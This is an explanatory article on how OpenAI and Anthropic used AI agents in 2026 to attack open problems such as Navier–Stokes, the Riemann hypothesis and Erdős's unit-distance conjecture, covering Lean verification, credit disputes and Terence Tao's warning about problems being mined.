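# The OpenAI–Anthropic race on open mathematics problems and Terence Tao's warning of September 2026

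## Open problems, machine-checked proofs and the people involved

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, used their AI models to work on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and their competition became widely known over two days in September. Just before midnight on Monday, September 7, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released proofs about the equations of fluid flow. They had collaborated privately and relied heavily on AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that twelve hours later OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a more famous question about similar equations, and a dispute over credit broke out. That Tuesday, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that good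 open problems were "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and might become scarce.

### Open problems and the lists that collect them

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. A proof is a chain of reasoning in which every step follows from accepted starting points or from earlier steps. Many open problems ask whether a claim holds in infinitely many cases, so checking the first billion cannot prove it. Refuting the claim can be much shorter, because it takes only one case where the claim fails, called a counterexample.

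Suppose someone conjectures that if the order of two numbers does not affect the result of an operation, the grouping of three numbers does not affect it either. Addition and multiplication fit this conjecture, but averaging does not. The average of two numbers is the same in either order, but averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with 4 and then 0 with the result gives 1. This one counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture.

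Counterexamples are not always this cheap. The Navier–Stokes problem is at bottom a yes-or-no question, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* explains: either the equations always have smooth solutions, or there is some specific situation in which they break down. OpenAI's answer was a counterexample, a swirling flow whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. Describing such a flow is one thing. Proving that it obeys the equations and really does break down is where the work lies. (There are also questions that the standard axioms of mathematics settle neither way, so that no proof and no counterexample will ever turn up.)

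Mathematicians publish lists of open problems partly to tell each other where they are stuck. A newcomer can pick a problem from a list knowing that others have tried it and will care about the answer. One such list dates from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had settled only one, the Poincaré conjecture, before AI was involved. Navier–Stokes was settled next, followed by the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026. In early December the institute had still not decided who should get the money, since its rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a running news feed.

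The Erdős problems are a more modest and much longer list. The twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, and the website erdosproblems.com collects them and tracks their status. Some are deep, while others are closer to puzzles. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that the problems are mostly individual ones whose solutions need not have wider implications. Solutions to the obscure ones often go unnoticed.

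The Erdős problems give AI companies a long list of precise questions without known answers on which to test their models. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), published that August, credited the list with AI's greatest mathematical successes up to then. But the number solved is a poor measure of a model's ability, because "open" on such a site can simply mean that nobody has found the answer in print. Tao (2025) reported one case in which a search of an online encyclopedia of number sequences, with some help from AI, turned up an existing proof. Many of the early AI solutions also proved less original than they looked, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. The solution in that article's title is more impressive. It came from one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, settled a question that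 had defeated prominent mathematicians, and seems to have used a method that was new for problems of the kind.

### What Lean checks

Human referees can miss a false step in a long proof, and AI increases this risk because a model can write a polished argument that hides the weak step. Tao made this point at a conference in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). His remedy is formalisation, which means writing a theorem and its proof in a computer language so that a machine can check them. The laboratories also use this method. The usual language is Lean, developed by the Lean FRO, a nonprofit that Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, places under an organisation called Convergent Research.

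A proof in Lean is code in which each step must follow, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms or theorems already in the system. A single missing step stops the proof from compiling, so writing one is slow work for a person. In *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Hartnett describes how Tao taught himself Lean in October 2023 by formalising a ten-page proof of his own. He thought it might take a week, but it took nearly a month. The hard parts were easy to formalise, but he was delayed by facts no mathematician would bother to write down, such as that three numbers all greater than 1 add up to at least 3. To prove this, he had to find a lemma in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have already formalised. He also had to specify what kind of number each 3 was, since Lean treats the whole number 3 and the real number 3 as different objects.

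When a proof compiles in Lean, the formal statement is almost certainly true, but Lean can't check whether it is the statement people had in mind. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Someone in a hurry might enter it in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. That version is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A one-line disproof of it would be correct and would pass the checker, but it would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

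A slip like this is easy to spot in a one-line statement. The Navier–Stokes problem is harder to check because it rests on definitions of smoothness, finite energy and what counts as a solution, and an error in any of them could turn a hard question into an easy one. As Quanta Magazine notes, people must still do the crucial work of comparing the formal statement with the intended one. Machine checking still saves the reader a lot of work, because they only have to study the statement and the definitions beneath it, and can leave the proof to the machine even if it runs to a hundred thousand lines. A Lean check does not establish whether the result is new or whether anybody understands the argument.

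### How a laboratory attacks a problem

One evening in October 2025, Ernest Ryu of UCLA began using ChatGPT to work on a question about an optimisation method from 1983. The model kept producing wrong proofs that were correct in parts. Working in a single chat window, Ryu checked each attempt himself, kept the correct parts and fed them back with a new prompt. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that this process produced a proof of a simplified version after about twelve hours over three days, and a proof of the full version after a few more days.

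The big runs of 2026 repeat that loop of attempt, selection and renewed attempt on a scale too large for anyone to follow line by line. They start from an internal model, one that the laboratory uses but has not released. Anthropic had one too. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that, months before the proof, a version of Claude that only Anthropic's researchers could use went well beyond earlier results about the Riemann hypothesis, which dated back decades. The laboratory then runs many copies of its model as agents, which work through many steps by themselves using tools such as code and search.

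OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes one such run. OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other, and gave them a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code. Because nobody knew what the answer would be, OpenAI gave some groups versions of the problem that asked for a proof and others versions that asked for a disproof. The researchers also assigned easier, related problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents over from other problems and added the new solution to their prompts.

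OpenAI had encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to condense the most useful insights from each group, and shared these among the groups as new prompts. The group that found the answer had received such prompts and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It succeeded about 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

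The agents did the mathematics, but people chose the problems, decided which partial successes deserved more computing power and arranged for the groups to learn from each other. They also paid for the computing, which cost far more than a mathematician's research budget could cover. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (chunks of text, each a short word or part of one) across all the problems they tried. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison used OpenAI's public prices to calculate that the same amount of text from GPT-6 Astra would cost 15 million dollars, but he noted that nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run.

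Only about 130 billion of those tokens went on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had aimed its agents at every open Millennium problem and a few others, but apart from the viscosity-free question it did not say how the other attempts went. Announcements from laboratories generally have this problem. In the spring Tao had spoken to Quanta Magazine of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures." In 2025 he and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University had joined two mathematicians at Google DeepMind to test the company's AlphaEvolve, a system that breeds computer programs in search of better solutions, on 67 problems. By contrast, they published all their results. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the remaining eight.

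### Terence Tao before September 2026

Tao, a professor at UCLA, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in 2006. His research includes work on prime numbers and the Navier–Stokes equations, and he has blogged about it since 2007. In 2014, on a panel of prizewinners, he predicted that mathematicians would one day work in teams of hundreds and that computers would check their papers. According to Hartnett, the other panelists found this preposterous.

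Tao's most famous remark about AI dates from September 2024, when he tried o1, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, on a challenging problem in complex analysis. With plenty of hints it reached a correct solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas and made some serious mistakes. He compared working with it to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The phrase went viral. Tao soon protested, in an interview reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), that people had misread it and that he had never meant to equate the tool with a graduate student in every respect. The full remark was closer to praise than the phrase suggests. Earlier models had reminded him of an actually incompetent student, and he thought one or two more rounds of improvement might produce a competent one.

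That same month he started a project called Equational Theories. Its aim was to take 4,694 short algebraic laws, of the same kind as the commutative and associative laws, and determine for every pair whether the first implies the second. That makes 22 million questions, each requiring a proof or a counterexample. Volunteers using simple scripts settled more than 99 per cent of them within days. Automated provers and human mathematical work settled most of the rest, and by the following March only four were left. The mathematician John Baez called the project "a colossal waste of time", though he later admitted that one of the structures it turned up was new to him. Tao regarded it as a pilot for a new kind of mathematics, in which machines handle the many easy cases and people work on the hard ones.

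He expected AI to do something similar to the research literature. Around the end of 2025 he told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would go through thousands of conjectures and solve many of them, including a few quite high-profile ones. This did not alarm him, because computers, he said, had taken over whole fields before and mathematicians had moved on to harder things. He also thought standard techniques would probably not solve the most famous problems, on which dozens of people had already spent years.

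By March 2026 he was routinely using AI to search the literature, write code, draw figures, run long calculations and quickly check whether an idea was worth pursuing. He said the models were "ready for primetime" because in mathematics and theoretical physics they now saved more time than they wasted. He still saw them as assistants with few deep ideas. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in publishing praise for its models, but it fits what he was telling journalists that spring. In the same account, he anticipated his September warning by saying that as problems become easy to solve, choosing the right one becomes the scarce skill.

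This record does not suggest that Tao opposes AI, but his emphasis shifted over the summer. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he asked his colleagues to assume that AI would soon manage a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and to consider what they wanted mathematics to be for. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* summarises the talk. He argued that AI was already good at producing and verifying proofs, but that a result succeeds only when people can explain, accept and use it, and eventually put it in a textbook. He complained that it is hard to see how current tools reach their results. He also urged mathematicians to decide where AI belongs in their subject before outsiders did.

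On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that Navier–Stokes had until recently been on course to become "one of the most promising examples of an AI-assisted success story." He now thought it increasingly realistic that a mostly AI-generated solution would appear and spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Rumours of a solution were already circulating, so this was not pure foresight. But he wrote it before there was any OpenAI result to resent, and it concerned the sort of problem that he had expected to hold out nine months earlier.

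## What OpenAI and Anthropic each announced, May to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had been announcing mathematical results for more than three months when Tao wrote this. They continued until the first week of December, when they issued a joint statement. The table lists the main announcements and, in the last column, people outside the laboratory who contributed to the work or judged it.

| Date (2026) | Laboratory | Problem | Kind of result | Proof and check | Others involved |
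|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI | Unit distances in the plane | Disproof of Erdős's conjecture | Written proof; outside mathematicians | Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper |
| Late May | Anthropic | Unit distances in the plane | Second disproof | Written proof | Daniel Litt compared it with OpenAI's |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Zeros of the zeta function | Partial result | Written paper | — |
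| 4 September | Anthropic | Fermat's Last Theorem | Formalisation of a known proof | Lean | Prove2Me team at Columbia |
| 7 September | Anthropic (Alpöge) | Fluid equations, forced | Blowup | Lean | Tristan Buckmaster, New York University |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Blowup | Lean | Credit in dispute |
| 6 October | OpenAI | Several hundred problems, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Proofs and disproofs | Lean for some | Advisory group of mathematicians |
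| 20 November | Anthropic (Alpöge) | Euler and Navier–Stokes, unforced | Blowup | Lean | Buckmaster; Matei Coiculescu on Euler |
| 20 November | Anthropic (Alpöge, with an internal Claude model) | Riemann hypothesis, generalised form | Proof | Lean, plus independent checkers | Lean and Mathlib communities |
| 24 November | OpenAI | Fourier transform; linear programming; polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Exact operation count; algorithm; disproof | Lean for Fourier and Hirsch | — |
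| 30 November | Anthropic | Lattice cryptography | One attack, three results supporting security | Lean | A panel of cryptographers |
| 5 December | Both | Cryptography now in use | Weaknesses, with methods withheld | British cybersecurity agency | US government |

The number of rows is a poor way to compare the two companies, because one row covers several hundred results and the Fermat row covers a theorem that a mathematician had proved three decades earlier.

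### The unit-distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance one and each pair is shared by two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. The squared distance between two points with whole-number coordinates is a sum of two squares. The number 5 is 1² + 2², and swapping the terms and changing their signs gives eight grid points at distance √5 from any given point. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², which gives sixteen points at distance √65. For 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, there are thirty-two. Each further prime of the right kind doubles the count. Erdős therefore chose a number with many such primes and shrank the grid until the corresponding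 distance became 1. Nearly every point is then at distance 1 from many others, provided the grid is much wider than that distance. Because of this condition, a grid of n points allows only about log n / log log n primes. Doubling the count that many times gives roughly n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1, where C is a constant.

The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero very slowly as n grows, since log log n is still below 6 when n = 10¹⁰⁰. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so any excess over 1 in the exponent must tend to zero. The best proven upper bound was much weaker. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter showed in 1984 that the number of pairs cannot exceed a constant times n^(4/3), and over the next four decades nobody substantially improved either the upper or the lower bound.

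On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The original argument gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that 0.014 works. The gain is too small to see in a drawing, because the factor n^0.014 does not reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, and it allowed only an excess in the exponent that shrinks towards zero, so any fixed δ disproves it.

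The construction starts from Erdős's idea. Grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The many ways of writing 1,105 as a sum of two squares come from factoring it among those numbers. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have more symmetries and so yield many more differences of length one. It used class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well, but nobody had expected them to matter for points in a plane.

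According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, but the paper names only OpenAI as its author. Nine outside mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, published a simplified and slightly more general version of the proof alongside the paper. OpenAI had good reason to bring them in. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, had posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website and was later one of the nine, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Shein (2026) recalls in *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Another of the nine, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, called the new proof "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far"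 in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

Anthropic soon responded with its own proof. Its employees gave the problem to isolated copies of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, running on its Claude Mythos model. According to The Decoder, these copies develop approaches, one copy summarises them, and further copies use the summary to work independently. Mythos often took a different approach from OpenAI's model and reached what the Anthropic engineer Sholto Douglas called a "cute, simple proof". It reportedly also found OpenAI's solution. Litt judged Anthropic's result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's.

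A problem like this is much easier to solve once someone else has solved it. Isolating the copies can keep them from reading the published proof, but Anthropic's staff chose the problem because they already knew a model could solve it. Still, Douglas had a point when he saw in the result a "serious overhang" of discoveries waiting to be made. Anthropic already had a model that could refute a famous conjecture, and it announced this only after OpenAI had shown which problem to try.

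### Fermat's Last Theorem, proved in 1995 and formalised in 2026

In early September Anthropic published what it called "the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem". Claude had formalised a known argument. Pierre de Fermat wrote down the claim around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in May 1995. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026), which dates Anthropic's post to 4 September, distinguishes formalising the proof from solving the problem.

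The history of Wiles's proof shows why anyone would want this. He presented a first version in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to close with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The published proof is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work, little of which existed in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort to formalise the proof since 2024, and people expected it to take years.

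Claude took eleven days, from 7 to 17 August, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Its early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, moved the agents to a platform called Prove2Me. He and Shuze Chen had built it with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026), their laboratory at Columbia. Prove2Me keeps a map of theorem statements and their dependencies, so an agent can see what to prove next without remembering everything that came before. Dozens of agents then worked in parallel, following Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument. Peng's mathematical input was limited to occasional instructions about which part to do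 first.

The agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, which is 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They used an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. It produced about six billion tokens, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI's agents produced on Navier–Stokes. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that following a known approach takes much less computation than finding a new one.

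Buzzard said that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics, and that such machine-written code is now "robust enough to be built upon". The second remark matters more for later events, because a laboratory whose model can write 13 million lines of correct Lean can also release a new proof in Lean, without a readable paper, and expect people to believe it, as a mathematician at Anthropic did in November.

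### The Riemann hypothesis

A smooth formula closely predicts how prime numbers thin out along the number line. There are 455,052,511 primes up to ten billion, and the formula is off by only about 3,100. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how large this error can become. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error to the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers at which that function equals zero. A zero whose real part is β can cause an error of roughly x^β in the count of primes up to x. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have real part exactly 1/2 (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The error would then grow no faster than roughly the square root of x, which is the best possible bound.

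In the summer, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros proved to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic published the result on 10 August in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The result does not rule out zeros off the line, and a single one would make the hypothesis false. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

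OpenAI went further on 6 October with a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker statement keeps all the zeros at least a fixed distance from real part 1, rather than on one line, so the error in the prime count is at most x to some fixed power below 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one. The proof introduced no new concepts but combined familiar ideas, including techniques that Radziwiłł had helped to develop. By mid-October, he and other number theorists had begun to work out how these ideas fit together.

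Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis from the zeta function to a family of related functions. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge used an internal AI model. In his own statement, Alpöge calls it only Claude.

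That statement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives some idea of who did what. The proof developed from Stepanov's argument about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and an analogue of the hypothesis had already been proved. Stepanov's method uses a function that vanishes many times over at the same points. It is hard to find anything similar among the whole numbers, where, as Alpöge puts it, one would have to do something like differentiate an integer. He and Claude had new ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work from there to the right general one. They then looked at replacing repeated vanishing with chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √X links in the chain for a sum over the numbers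 up to X, a detail Alpöge expected to astonish his colleagues. By his account, Claude far outpaced him near the end.

His timeline of the work begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about a "Stepanov determinant", and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis. So Anthropic's greatest success in mathematics seems to owe something to OpenAI's work, which Anthropic could use because OpenAI had published it.

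Alpöge released only the Lean code, which runs to 17 million lines, and no paper, because written versions came to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The obvious risk, a faulty formal statement like a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, was small because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted before there was any proof. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. This leaves very little room for error,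 though at that point hardly anyone could explain how the argument worked.

### OpenAI's results of 24 November

Four days later OpenAI released solutions to three old problems about how fast computers can do certain basic tasks.

The Fourier transform converts n measurements, of a sound wave for instance, into the strengths of n frequencies. Computing these directly takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which came into general use in the 1960s, needs about n log n. OpenAI's October release had already improved on this, but so slightly that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the new running time with log n raised to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". In November OpenAI lowered the exponent to one half and proved that it can go no lower. The result holds for linear circuits, procedures in which each step adds fixed multiples of earlier numbers,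 and it has a Lean proof, according to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026). For a million measurements, n² is a trillion, n log n is about 20 million and n√(log n) is about 4.5 million. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large enough to make a theoretically faster method useless in practice. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but thought that anyone who harped on this had misunderstood how mathematics progresses.

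The other two results concern linear programming, the task of finding the best value of a quantity such as profit under limits on resources such as labour and materials. Geometrically, the limits enclose a polyhedron, usually in many dimensions, and a best solution sits at one of its corners. The simplex method, which dates from 1947, starts at a corner and moves along edges to better ones. It usually works well, but mathematicians have built examples on which standard versions take an enormous number of steps. Algorithms guaranteed to be efficient have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they take grows with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI produced a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose step count depends only on the number of variables and limits. Nobody had known whether such an algorithm existed.

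In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a polyhedron. Francisco Santos refuted the precise version in 2010, but a looser one survived. This version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, says that the length of the path is bounded by some polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. OpenAI refuted it with a counterexample that was checked in Lean. On some polyhedra, even the shortest path between two corners is too long for any such bound. A method that walks along edges therefore cannot be efficient on them if it starts at the wrong corner, however it picks its steps, and the new algorithm for linear programming must get its guarantee in some other way. OpenAI settled the conjecture and the question of whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm on the same day. Sophie Huiberts, who works on these questions, called them the two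 big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, whose results an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to some other point is very hard when the grid is poorly described, and an encryption scheme can use this difficulty to protect a message. Cryptographers hope that such schemes will withstand quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption in use today. Practical schemes keep keys short by using structured lattices, which have extra symmetry that an attacker may be able to exploit.

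Three of the papers support the security of certain lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical efficient method might take a billion steps, a quasi-polynomial one 10³⁰, and an exponential one about 10³⁰¹. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards that rest on structured lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised continuing the move to these standards because quantum computers are known to threaten the older systems.

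### Where the laboratories competed and where they cooperated

OpenAI and Anthropic both worked on the unit-distance problem, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which are among the problems that people outside mathematics may have heard of. The lead changed repeatedly. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that, after OpenAI's September result on Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger proof on 20 November that needs no outside force.

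The two companies overlapped less outside the famous problems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported results in coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity and several other fields, according to Axios. Some of OpenAI's announcements were plainly marketing. It had an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a claim about networks that had been open for half a century, and timed the proof to the model's full public release, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Anthropic announced fewer results and relied more on one person. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose report Torres summarises, contrasts the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The contrast is fair for October, but OpenAI's staff also steered their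 Navier–Stokes agents a good deal.

Not all the entries belong to a laboratory alone. The fluid results are as much Buckmaster's as Alpöge's. Tao lists Coiculescu as the third author of the Euler proof and describes it as written "with heavy AI assistance". The Riemann proof is harder to assign because Alpöge published it on his own website under his own name, but he works for Anthropic, used a model unavailable to outsiders, and discussed the timing of the announcement with the company's leadership. Google DeepMind was also competing. In May, a team that includes researchers from that company reported an agent that had solved nine open Erdős problems, with Lean checking its steps (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*).

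On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but they said the public faced no immediate threat and the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

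In every earlier case, a laboratory gained credit by publishing first. This time both laboratories gave up that credit, which is easier when the only known rival does the same. As a result, outside mathematicians have no proof to examine. The best independent evidence comes from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports the agency's view that the discovery is new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use.

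## Navier–Stokes in September 2026: the result, the rumour and the dispute over credit

The joint statement on cryptography came three months after a much less friendly exchange, in which Buckmaster publicly questioned how OpenAI had come to work on Navier–Stokes. The results he and Alpöge released superficially resemble OpenAI's but differ in ways that matter for credit.

### The equations and the four versions of the prize problem

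The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid of density 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point and time. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate of change of velocity at a fixed spot, and (u · ∇)u is the rate of change due to the parcel moving to a spot where the flow is different. The terms on the right side are the forces on the parcel. The pressure term −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure to low. The viscous term νΔu is friction between neighbouring parcels, which evens out differences in velocity, and ν measures how viscous the fluid is. The term f is any outside force, such as the push of a stirring spoon. The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as out of it. Setting ν to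 zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

Whether a flow can break down depends largely on the relative size of the nonlinear term, (u · ∇)u, and the viscous term, which represents friction. Doubling the speed everywhere quadruples the nonlinear term but only doubles the viscous term, so friction matters less in fast flows. Halving the size of a swirl while keeping its speed doubles the nonlinear term but quadruples the viscous term, so friction matters more at small scales. If a swirl doubles its speed each time it halves its size, both terms grow eightfold and their ratio stays the same.

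Charles Fefferman's official statement of the prize problem gives four versions, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Version A is the claim that every smooth initial flow in infinite space stays smooth for ever if no outside force acts on it. Version B is the same claim for flows that are periodic in all three directions. Version C is the claim that, in infinite space, some smooth initial flow and smooth force have no smooth solution of bounded energy that lasts for ever. Version D is the periodic counterpart of C.

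OpenAI established C and D. This does not refute A or B, because only C and D allow an outside force. A and C could both be true, since fluids might always stay smooth without an outside force but break down under a carefully chosen one. Most experts had paid little attention to this difference. Scientific American reports that they usually write the problem without the force, on the assumption that any blowup should be the same with or without it. Shurui Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that the forced problem is expected to be much easier than the unforced one and is less interesting.

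Still, the forced problem is hard. OpenAI's written proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, starts from the fact that one can write down any incompressible flow, put it into the first equation and call whatever is left over f. With no limits on f, blowup would therefore be easy to produce. But if the speed goes to infinity, the leftover force normally does too, and C requires a force that stays smooth. The difficulty is to find a flow for which the individual terms in the equation become infinite but cancel to leave a smooth force.

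### How the vortex breaks down

In OpenAI's result, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, with fluid spiralling in towards a vertical axis. The fluid cannot pile up there, so it leaves upwards and downwards. Without friction, a parcel's distance from the axis times its rotational speed stays constant, so the parcel speeds up as it moves inwards, like a skater pulling in her arms. Viscosity carries some of this angular momentum back outwards, but the inflow keeps bringing in enough for the core to spin ever faster as it shrinks.

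Infinite speed need not take infinite energy, as a toy calculation with illustrative numbers shows. The energy of a spinning cylinder of fluid is proportional to its radius squared, times its length, times its speed squared. If the radius halves and the speed rises by half while the length stays the same, the cylinder contains a quarter as much fluid, and each bit of fluid has 2.25 times as much energy, so the total falls to about 56 per cent. After ten such steps, the speed has grown almost 58-fold, while the energy has fallen to about 0.3 per cent of its original value.

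In the actual proof, halving the core's radius roughly doubles the speed and halves the length. The volume falls to an eighth and the energy per unit volume quadruples, so the core's energy roughly halves. This is also very nearly the scaling that keeps (u · ∇)u and friction in balance. The radius shrinks like the square root of the time remaining, so each halving uses up three quarters of that time, and infinitely many halvings fit into a finite time.

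In its announcement, OpenAI compares the core to spaghetti because it becomes ever more slender. This is true in the limit, but the ratio of length to radius grows very slowly. It grows like the remaining time raised to the power −h, where h is less than 1/100, so the remaining time must shrink by a factor of more than 10³⁰ for the ratio to double.

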